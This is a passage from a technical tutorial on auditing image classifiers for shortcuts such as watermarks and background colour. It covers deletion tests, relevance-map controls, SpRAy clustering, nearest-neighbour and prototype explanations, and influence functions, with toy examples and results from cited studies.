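| Fill | Order of deletion | Start | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Sky first | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Grey | Bird first | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Sky blue | Sky first | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
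| Sky blue | Bird first | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

With a grey fill, a random deletion order would average 1.6, so the correct map does better than chance and the map that picks the bird does worse. With a sky-blue fill, the score never falls, so the deletion test misses the shortcut, as the masking methods did with that fill.

*FRInGe* (2026) blurs the deleted pixels, replacing each with the average over a window about a tenth of the image wide. A clear blue sky stays blue when blurred, so a deletion test with this fill can completely miss a colour shortcut, though it should work for a small tag with sharp letters.

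Fills unlike anything in the training data cause a different problem. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With an extremely dark fill, the best method had an area of 0.346 and a random order had 0.355, so the test barely separated them. When they instead made the transformer ignore the deleted patches in its attention step, which requires no fill, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The fill also changed which method ranked first. Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, but that matters little here because a map can still be faithful to a weak classifier.

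A random pixel order is worth including in every test, because without it a score close to chance might look respectable. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) included one when testing heat maps for classifiers of defects on semiconductor wafers. Lower scores are better in this test. For one convolutional network, the heat maps scored 0.544 and the random order 0.508, so the maps were worse than chance. For another, the two were nearly equal, at 0.486 and 0.498. For a vision transformer, attention rollout scored 0.221 and the random order 0.480.

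Ranking pixels by absolute relevance, as *FRInGe* does, complicates deletion tests because strong evidence against the class is deleted early, which raises the score. Small cues also require small deletion steps, because with steps of 5%, a map that ranked a tiny tag first would score the same as one that ranked it just inside the top 5%. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) notes that the evidence in a very large image can cover less than 0.01% of it, so it uses a logarithmic scale. The paper also warns that deletion scores can reflect the shape of the removed region instead of its content, since the network may still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

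*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion tests place no constraint on the computation inside the network, so even a clean pass has limited meaning. Like the maps themselves, the tests also don't show which property of the sky mattered.

### Comparing with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness or colour. It has no training and no access to the classifier, so its output can look like a good relevance map without explaining anything about the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared relevance maps with edge images and found some of them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had also failed the randomization test.

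They traced the resemblance to how convolutional networks work. Suppose a network has a single 3 × 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby positions where the response is positive. In a uniform area the responses are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some responses are positive and others aren't, so the gradient changes there, even if the filter is random.

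A common edge detector is the Laplace filter, which subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. The user applies it to the test image, takes absolute values and correlates the result with the relevance map. A high correlation is a warning, but it doesn't prove the map wrong, because a good classifier may well use the outlines of objects. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) therefore used randomization to check its maps, which looked like edge drawings. After all the weights were randomized, the old and new maps for 100 images had a correlation of only 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%.

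The comparison also misses maps that follow brightness instead of edges. The raw image makes a useful second control for those.

### Highlights in a region the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passes weight randomization even though it tends to highlight regions that don't affect the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this error in an experiment presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. They took a version of VGG16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of its last 14 × 14 grid to the later layers. This stopped the network from using a strip at the bottom of every image, 54 pixels high and 24% of the area. The correct class was still among the network's top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% without the blocked strip.

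They then made images with two objects of the same class, one of them in the strip. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values inside the strip and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score zero. Grad-CAM scored about 22%, and EigenCAM, another class-activation method, scored more than 50%. A uniform map would score $\sqrt{0.24}$, or 49%.

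Grad-CAM makes this error because it uses a single weight for each feature map. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in both a top cell and a bottom cell, and the class score is 4 times the top cell's value and doesn't depend on the bottom cell. The gradients are 4 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 2 and assigns 2 to both cells, before any constant scaling. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell's value by its own gradient and gets 4 and 0. It was the only one of the eight methods in the experiment to score exactly zero.

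In the breast MRI tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM had a better (lower) deletion area than HiResCAM, 0.336 against 0.417, so HiResCAM isn't clearly the best choice for everyone. A method can order most patches well and still put relevance in places that don't matter, because the area under the curve averages over the whole image. If the diagnosis depends on one highlighted region, the checker should cover that region alone and see whether the score changes.

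### Clustering maps with SpRAy

Looking at maps one at a time is impractical for thousands of images, and a shortcut may appear in only a few of them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person can look at a few examples from each. They computed an LRP map for every image of a class, shrank the maps to the same small size and grouped them by spectral clustering.

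The clustering starts from a table $S$ of similarities between maps. Delzer and Bender describe one common choice, in which $h_i$ is map $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad L = I - D^{-1}S$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of $S$. If the maps form $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, and a vector $v$ is 1 for every map in one group and 0 elsewhere, then $Sv = Dv$, so $Lv = 0$. Each group therefore contributes one eigenvalue of zero. Real groups overlap a little, so these eigenvalues are close to zero. A clear jump after the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue suggests $k$ groups, and an ordinary clustering method can then assign each map to a group.

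The best-known result concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches rather than a neural network. SpRAy separated the classifier's relevance maps for "horse" into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a photographer's source tag in a bottom corner, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag.

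People had already found the tag by inspecting individual maps, so this result mainly showed that SpRAy could recover a known fault without guidance. SpRAy also revealed a new fault in a neural network trained on the same data. For some aeroplane pictures, the network relied on the mostly plain blue padding that made the images square. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

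SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it tends to split one shortcut into several groups when the cue appears in different places across images. The two groups for the horse tag are a mild example. Delzer and Bender recommend trying relevance from deeper layers, where properties that overlap in the image may appear in separate feature maps. They used SpRAy's groups as labels for repairing classifiers, and found that the method worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small.

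### Averaging relevance over named segments

A segment attribution table groups relevance by what it falls on instead of where it falls. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a second model to divide each image into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". For a segment $M$ with $|M|$ pixels and relevance $a_p$ at pixel $p$, the table records

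$$\left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} a_p\right|$$

Dividing by the number of pixels keeps large segments from ranking high just because of their size. Taking the absolute value only after averaging lets positive and negative relevance within a segment cancel. The tables for many images are then combined by averaging each named segment's rank over the images that contain it.

To test this, they put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures and trained networks to separate zebras from horses. The watermark's high rank became clear once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one. At 25%, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so comparing accuracy would have done little to reveal the shortcut. When the shortcut was strongest, the difference reached 50 points.

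The result depends heavily on the list of segments. Hinns and Martens prompted the segmentation model with twelve names, and included "watermark" because they had added the watermark to the images themselves. A shortcut gets no row if it isn't on the list, if the segmentation model fails to find it, or if it has no segment of its own, as with a tint.

Edges may also distort the ranking. Hinns and Martens widened every segment by two pixels because relevance tended to be highest at segment borders. Small segments have more border for their size, so eyes might rank highly even in a table made from an edge detector's output. Eyes did rank first for Chihuahuas, which is reasonable for a dog classifier, but a table computed from edges alone would show how much of that rank comes from the network.

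### A watermark that stands out whatever the network learned

SpRAy and segment tables both rely on the assumption that a highlighted watermark indicates something the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of this dataset. In the class-dependent version, 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half the pictures in each class had the watermark, so it gave no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks.

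The networks trained on the class-dependent version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute relevance per pixel in the watermark area by the average over the whole image, so a value of 2 means twice the image's average. Without a visible watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. The table gives the averages with the watermark present.

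| Method | Class-dependent in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, separate positive and negative rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Deconvolution is an older method closely related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is related to expected gradients. All five highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The Laplace filter, which does not use the networks, scored 1.7.

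They also calculated R², the share of the variation between images that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been class-dependent or balanced in training explained 2% or 3%. This training effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but too small to be used to judge a single map.

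The networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most relevance. Their maps may be partly faithful, since the watermark lowered these networks' AUC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the class-dependent test images. The balanced networks are the cleaner control because their AUC hardly changed between the test sets. But even a balanced network might use the watermark's pixels to subtract its effect from the animal underneath. Those pixels would then contribute to the calculation without being a shortcut, and a relevance map can't distinguish the two cases.

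In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used a non-localized shortcut. They took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, a much larger drop than with the watermark. But however the networks were trained, the share of relevance on the lightness channel depended mostly on the test image, with brighter images getting a larger share.

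Deconvolution was the exception, giving extra relevance to lightness in both darkened and brightened images, and only for networks that had learned the shortcut. That is the desired behaviour, but it's hard to recommend the method on this one result because it did no better than the others with the watermark.

### Signs, baselines and the horse

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel's relevance before averaging, which may have hidden a real difference. Suppose one network uses a watermark as evidence for "dog", and each watermark pixel gets a relevance of +1. A second network cancels out the watermark's effect, so half the watermark pixels get +1 and half get −1. The average absolute relevance is 1 for both networks, but the average signed relevance is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

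Some evidence suggests that signs carry this kind of information. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, it was the signs that changed. Delzer and Bender planted a shortcut in a classifier of smiling faces, where a bold watermark counted for "smiling" and against "not smiling". Hinns and Martens averaged before taking absolute values, and their watermark became more prominent as it became more common in training. None of these experiments repeated the comparison between class-dependent and balanced watermarks with signs kept, so we don't know how much better signed averages would do.

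But absolute values can't explain everything. Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with the pixel encoding inverted, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures and the accuracy stayed essentially the same, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermark *less* relevance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients gave the same result for the two kinds of network that had seen watermarks in training.

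The choice of baseline explains this. If $g$ is the gradient for a pixel of brightness $x$, gradient × input gives the pixel an absolute relevance of $x|g|$. After inversion, a network with the same outputs gives it $(1-x)|g|$, so a watermark pixel with brightness 0.9 drops from $0.9|g|$ to $0.1|g|$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero has the same problem, since zero now means white. The lightness result probably has the same cause, because a larger lightness value multiplies the gradient in that channel.

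Deconvolution and the other LRP rule still highlighted the watermark after inversion, which is consistent with a response to edges. So at least two mechanisms produce the effect, and changing the baseline would address only one. The experiments used a small convolutional network with default settings and left out Grad-CAM, so the size of the effect with other networks, settings or methods is unknown.

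The finding weakens the relevance-map evidence that the horse classifier relied on the tag. A bright tag in a corner might well have stood out on a map even if the classifier had ignored it, and SpRAy could have grouped such maps together. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifier without relevance maps, by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the "horse" prediction much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

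A neural network trained for the same task also provided a useful control. Its map of the same horse picture highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its prediction. If the tag's appearance alone had determined the maps, the tag should have stood out in both. The comparison is imperfect because LRP needs different rules for the two kinds of classifier. A better control is a second network of the same design, trained on images without the suspected cue or with the cue balanced across classes. A checker can then compare the two networks' signed relevance in the same region of the same pictures.

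## Retrieving similar reference images

Unlike a relevance map, an embedding keeps the features apart but drops their locations, so comparing embeddings gives a checker a different kind of evidence. If $h$ and $h'$ are the embeddings of two images and $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$, then

$$|s_c(x)-s_c(x')| = |w_c\cdot(h-h')| \le \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

so images with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same class scores, whether or not they look alike to a person.

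The checker runs every image in a reference collection through the network once and stores the numbers from one layer, usually the embedding. The checker then does the same for the input, measures its distance to each stored image, and displays the nearest few with their labels and distances. The checker has to choose the layer, the distance measure and the pool of images to search, and each choice can hide errors.

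### A gull that looks convincing

Suppose the reference collection for the toy network has just two photographs, a gull over the sea and a crow on grass.

| Photograph | "Gull-like body" | "Blue" | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow against the sky (input) | 0.1 | 0.75 | – |
| Gull over the sea | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Crow on grass | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The gull image is nearest to the input because both show a bird against blue sky. On the body feature alone, the crow on grass matches the input exactly and the gull doesn't. But the prediction looks reasonable to a viewer who sees the input next to the image labelled "gull".

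The display doesn't show why the network represents two images as similar. The distance between them is computed from their differences, so a feature they share adds nothing to it. The retrieval is faithful, since the network does represent the images as similar, but the viewer goes wrong by guessing the reason.

Real embeddings produce such matches too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images without diagnostic labels. It represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they carried similar printed text. A classifier built on these embeddings wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two data sources. CLIP, a general-purpose network, matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly because of a logo in the corner of both. Since both pictures do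 show garbage trucks, a viewer comparing them would have no reason to doubt the match.

### Choosing the layer and the distance

The last layer before the class scores is usually the best choice for checking a classifier, because the scores are computed from it alone. Earlier layers retain image details that later layers discard. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues compared layers of VGG16 in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). For pairs of faces, similarity at the last feature layer depended mostly on the eyes or nose, while similarity at a middle layer depended on much more of the face. A simple classifier trained on the middle layer identified 62% of the faces in one collection, compared with 19% for the last layer. Neighbours from the middle layer might look like better matches, but they could match on features that don't affect the class scores.

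In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) applied the randomization test to neighbours. They ranked the training images by similarity to an input, once with a trained network and once with random weights. Distances between raw pixels failed the test because they don't use the network, so the ranking was the same both times. Similarity based on all the hidden layers combined also failed. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on the last hidden layer passed.

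Even on the last layer, the dot product's top match belonged to the predicted class only 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Euclidean distance and 89% for cosine similarity. One weakness of the dot product is that it favours images with large feature values. In the toy network, the crow photograph's dot product is 0.57 with itself but 0.61 with the image of the gull over the sea, so the gull image counts as more similar to the crow photograph than the photograph itself does.

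Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing loss gradients instead, meaning the directions in which each image would push the network's weights during training. The top match then had the predicted class in 99.6% of cases. For the weights of the final layer, some of this agreement is built in. If $p$ is the list of class probabilities and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the image's label and 0 elsewhere, the cosine similarity of two gradients is

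$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(p-y,\;p'-y')\,\cos(h,h')$$

With two classes, the first factor is +1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ. Embedding values are usually not negative, so an image from the other class can't rank first as long as the pool has a suitable one from the predicted class. Users find the resulting explanations sensible, but someone checking the classifier wants to know when the nearest images have the wrong label. Gradients are more useful for estimating training influence, which is a separate question.

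Another option is to weight the features by their importance for the decision. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) use as their baseline COLE-HP, which multiplies each feature by its classification weight before searching. In the toy network, this changes the distances to 0.8 for the gull and 3.0 for the crow on grass. The gull is closer by a wider margin than before, as it should be, because the network relies heavily on "blue".

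Even a well-chosen distance can return odd-looking neighbours that don't indicate a fault in the network. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes of their datasets into two large ones and trained networks to separate only those two. With cosine similarity on the last layer, the nearest image came from the same original class 64% of the time. If a network never had to tell cats from frogs, retrieving a frog for a cat is not evidence that it learned a shortcut.

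### Choosing which images to search

If the search covers only reference images from the predicted class, the results always seem to support the prediction. When the classifier calls a crow a gull, the search returns gulls, and in a large collection some of them will resemble the crow. The results would have looked much the same for a correct prediction, so they are weak evidence of whether the prediction is right.

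Searching all the images avoids this problem, though several shots of the same bird can fill the display and large classes can crowd out small ones. Adding the nearest images from the runner-up class helps guard against this and takes little extra work. For the crow, the display then shows the crow on grass next to the gull over the sea, so the viewer can compare the birds.

Earlier user studies, including one with ImageNet photographs and dog breeds, mostly showed neighbours from the predicted class only. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested including neighbours from other classes, using photographs of 200 bird species. They asked 60 people without special training to judge whether a classifier's predictions were right, with five reference images for each prediction. Half the predictions were wrong.

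| Reference images shown | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 91% | 78% |
| One from each of the five most probable classes | 80% | 51% |

The mixed set made people more suspicious of all predictions, even correct ones. But they also got better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, as the difference between the acceptance rates for the two grew from 13 to 29 percentage points. They still accepted half of the wrong predictions.

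It also helps to look at more than one neighbour per class, because neighbours as a group track the classifier's behaviour much better than any single one does. Nguyen and colleagues got only 60.2% accuracy when they re-ranked the likely classes by cosine similarity to the nearest image in each. A vote among the 20 nearest images in the whole training set reached 85.5%, close to the classifier's own 85.8%.

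### Finding out why two images match

Varied neighbours can show which feature the matched images share, without further computation. Suppose the collection also contains an aeroplane against the same sky, with the embedding (0, 0.75). Its distance from the crow is 0.1, so it ranks above the gull. The aeroplane doesn't look like the crow, which suggests that they matched because of the sky. Skipping images that closely resemble those already chosen leaves space for more varied neighbours.

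A more systematic way is to search on one feature at a time. *COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) retrieves separate training images for each of several features and highlights the matching regions. In the original two-image collection, "gull-like body" would retrieve the crow on grass and "blue" would retrieve the gull, so the conflict would be obvious. The complete system needs a special type of network and predicts by majority vote among the retrieved labels. Anyone can run the search alone on an ordinary embedding, but its features have no names.

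A relevance map of the similarity shows which parts of the two images produced the match. BiLRP, the method that Eberle and colleagues introduced, starts from the dot product of two embeddings and divides it among pairs of pixels, one from each image:

$$R(x,x') = \sum_{m} \mathrm{LRP}(h_m, x)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(h_m, x')$$

For each feature $m$ and each image, LRP makes a map of the feature's value. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every value in one image's map by every value in the other's. In a network with no constant terms, these products add up to the similarity.

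For the crow and the gull over the sea, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.6125, and "blue" accounts for 92% of it. In each picture the bird fills one cell, and the other three are blue. Each of the nine pairs of blue cells adds 0.0625, and the pair of birds adds 0.05. Lines drawn between the matching regions would nearly all run from sky to sea.

Eberle and colleagues also found unexpected sources of similarity in photographs. In one pair, each picture contained a large animal, but the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of one picture. In frames from a video of a golfer, part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass. BiLRP takes more computation than an ordinary relevance map because it needs an LRP pass for every feature of each image, so Eberle and colleagues first compressed the last layer to 100 numbers. Like other relevance maps, it shows which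 regions matter but not which property of them matters. If two photographs of birds both had a blue tint, BiLRP could connect the birds because of the tint without showing that the tint was the reason.

### Prototype networks

A classifier can also use similarity to make its predictions, instead of only to explain them afterwards. ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019, compares parts of an image with learned prototypes and computes the class scores from these comparisons alone. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys the networks that followed it.

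The network first turns the image into a grid, with a list of numbers $z_l$ for each cell $l$. It compares every cell with every prototype $p_j$. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity as

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_l,p_j) = \log\frac{\lVert z_l-p_j\rVert+1}{\lVert z_l-p_j\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the result finite when the match is exact. The network then keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the matches with learned weights, a scheme that *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) also uses to define the whole family:

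$$a_j = \max_l\,\mathrm{sim}(z_l,p_j), \qquad s_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\,a_j$$

Training repeats three steps. First, the network learns its features and prototypes while the final-layer weights stay fixed. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so the checker can look at a real patch for each prototype. Finally, it refits the final-layer weights.

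In the toy example, a patch of sea in the gull photograph has the same values, (0, 1), as a patch of sky in the crow photograph. If the sea patch were a prototype for "gull", the explanation would show a box around empty sky next to a patch of water. This would reveal the shortcut much more clearly than two whole photographs.

Later designs changed how the network learns and uses its prototypes. The table below lists accuracies on the same 200 bird species, taken from a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues in which every network started from the same pretrained design. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest network in the table.

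| Network | Main change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2019) | – | 81.1% |
| ProtoTree (2021) | Checks prototypes one after another in a decision tree | 82.2% |
| TesNet (2021) | Gives each class its own set of directions in the embedding | 86.5% |
| ProtoPool (2022) | Lets classes share prototypes | 85.5% |
| PIP-Net (2023) | Learns more consistent parts; can abstain if nothing matches | 82.0% |
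| LucidPPN (2025) | Treats colour separately from other properties | – |
| OPAL (2026) | Fixes the prototypes before training | – |

OPAL gives each class a few fixed directions, and all the directions compete for each cell of the grid. The class score depends on how well the strongest responses line up with that class's directions. This design removes the alternating steps, and Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary networks with the same backbone. However, prototypes are no longer tied to training patches, so a user has to infer what a direction stands for from the regions that activate it.

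Inspecting prototypes can reveal localized shortcuts. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) planted patches in bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet on them, and chose a version that relied on the patches. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed a planted patch. Finding them required looking through the whole set, but only once rather than for every prediction.

A prototype network is a new classifier, though, so it can't explain one that is already in use. Training a prototype network on the existing classifier's training data may reveal a shortcut in that data, but the checker must then test whether the existing classifier relies on it.

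### Where people and networks disagree

People don't always see a resemblance between the parts that a network matches. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of a prototype and the image region that matched it. They found the two similar in 43% of pairs for TesNet, the best network in the test, and in 40% for ProtoPNet. *HIVE* (2021) compared people's similarity ratings with ProtoTree's own scores and found almost no correlation (0.06).

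Some of this gap could arise because a rectangular patch doesn't show which property matched. The network might be comparing colour while the viewer compares shape. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this doesn't explain the whole gap. After they added imperceptible noise to bird photographs, a prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach better than the head, although the network still predicted the correct species.

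Their other experiment is more relevant to someone checking a classifier, because the failure it shows can happen without an attack on the network. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEGs and trained ProtoPNets on the resulting dataset. On compressed test images, the explanations looked sensible, with strong matches between similar parts of birds. On uncompressed versions of the same images, the similarity scores dropped sharply, because the networks relied on compression traces that the explanations didn't reveal.

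### Near misses

A near miss is an image that closely resembles the input but belongs to another class. For the crow misclassified as a gull, the near miss is the crow on grass. Their body features are equal, so the difference in gull score (3.2 against 0.2) comes entirely from "blue". Comparing these two images reveals the shortcut, which can't be seen from the nearest neighbour.

A real network has hundreds of features, and two images rarely differ in only one. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) trained VGG16 to separate teapots from vases and used cosine similarity to find the closest vase for a given teapot. It then listed the features relevant to only one of the two images. Ideally, such a list would contain something like "spout". The typical list had about 17 entries for the strongest features, those that made up the top quarter of the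 relevance, and about 100 for the weakest quarter. Someone still had to work out what each entry meant.

*Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis* (Kaufman and Levy, 2025) uses "near misses" differently, to mean the classes with the next-highest probabilities after the top prediction. For an image of a black swan, these are "American coot" and "goose". Averaged over many images, these probabilities show which classes a network tends to group together. This method doesn't require a reference collection, but it gives the viewer no image to compare.

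### Typical examples instead of near ones

The nearest images in the predicted class can also mislead. If the classifier reads a badly written 5 as a 4, the nearest 4s will tend to be badly written ones that resemble the 5. Typical 4s would make the mistake easier to see.

Ford and Keane tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that their participants were not expected to know. Their method first computes a median image $P_c$ for each class and finds up to seven regions that matter for recognising it. It then ranks each training image $N$ of the predicted class by how far it departs from the median in those regions:

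$$L(N) = \sum_i \lVert M_i\odot(N-P_c)\rVert^2$$

The mask $M_i$ keeps the pixels of region $i$ and blanks out the rest. The three images with the lowest values become the explanation. The input affects this formula only through its predicted class, so on its own the formula would choose the same three images for every digit classified as a 4.

In the study, 98 participants judged 36 predictions, half of which were wrong. One group saw typical examples and the other saw the nearest neighbours from COLE-HP.

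| Result | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = surely correct) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Correct judgements | 70% | 65% |
| Time per digit | 12.9 s | 15.7 s |

Typical examples made people more doubtful of wrong predictions without reducing their confidence in correct ones. The improvement was modest, and participants did not find these examples more helpful or trust the system more. Since both methods searched only the predicted class, the study doesn't show whether typical examples would work better than a display that includes the runner-up class. The digits were also clean and centred, but a median of bird photographs would be a blur, so the method would need a different definition of "typical" for such images.

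Typical examples help people judge a prediction, but they reveal less about why the network made it. If most gulls in the training data are over the sea, the typical example will also show a gull over the sea, so the viewer still can't tell whether the network relied on the bird or the water.

### Errors that neighbours expose well

When a classifier confuses classes, the neighbours have a mixture of labels. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a bird wrongly classified as a Caspian tern closely resembles the Caspian terns in the training set. The viewer learns that other species look almost the same only when images from other likely classes appear beside them. If people can barely tell the neighbours from the two classes apart either, the classifier may not be using a shortcut.

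Wrong labels near the input are even easier to spot, because the label visibly doesn't match the picture. For example, a misclassified tiger would appear next to other tigers labelled "tiger cat". *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) searched for such cases across whole classes. It described each training image by how much each feature contributed to its class score, grouped the images of each class, and examined the image closest to each group's centre. Besides the tigers, this revealed buses labelled "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, and butterflies labelled "lacewing", a different insect. The groups also revealed possible shortcuts, such as dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences. One group of milk cans stood out because the pictures were blurry, so this approach can sometimes detect a non-localized shortcut.

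An input unlike the training data may have no close neighbour. The distance that counts as close depends on the network, so a sensible threshold is based on how far ordinary held-out images are from their nearest neighbours. The threshold can fail if image processing changes later. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a detector that flags defective products by their pixel distance from defect-free ones. Switching to a smoother method of resizing the images raised the share of defects it missed from 4% to 26%. The smoothing removed fine detail that contributed to the distances, so defective products seemed closer to normal ones.

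Embeddings have a different weakness, because they measure only the features the network has learned. A chest X-ray might activate neither feature in the toy network, which would put it at (0, 0), 0.1 from the crow on grass. No reasonable distance threshold would flag it, but anyone shown the X-ray next to its nearest neighbour would notice the problem immediately.

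## Tracing a prediction to the training images behind it

An image can be the input's nearest neighbour without having affected what the network learned. The image of the gull over the sea would match the crow photograph just as well if the gull image had been left out of training. To find where a fault came from, a checker needs to estimate training influence, which is how much the prediction would change if an image were left out of training.

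The training examples most similar to an input are not always the ones that most influence the model's prediction. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) trained a version of CLIP to match photographs with captions. For each of 100 photograph-caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples, under 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. Removing the pair's nearest neighbours lowered the similarity between photograph and caption by 0.11, while removing the examples with the highest estimated influence lowered it by 0.36. In one case the nearest neighbour, a polar bear, had a negative influence. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs.

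### Influence functions

The obvious way to measure influence is to remove an image, retrain and compare, but this takes one training run per image. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished network. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, the error on image $z$ when the network has weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all $n$ images. If image $z$ then counts slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the minimum moves by some $\Delta$. The gradient at the new minimum must again be zero, which gives

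$$0 \approx H\Delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z), \qquad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the loss on a test image $z'$ changes by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that the loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ helped.

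The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the training image pushes the network's weights. It is small for images that the network already fits well, so images with a high loss tend to have more influence. The gradient $\nabla L(z')$ describes which changes to the weights would affect the test image. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for how much the other training images resist the push. If the loss curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same push moves the weights only a quarter as far in the first direction. When Koh and Liang left this term out of the influence calculation for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the test image's label seemed helpful, although many were harmful.

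A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so programs approximate its effect without writing it out. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks rarely satisfy this assumption, so programs usually add a damping constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

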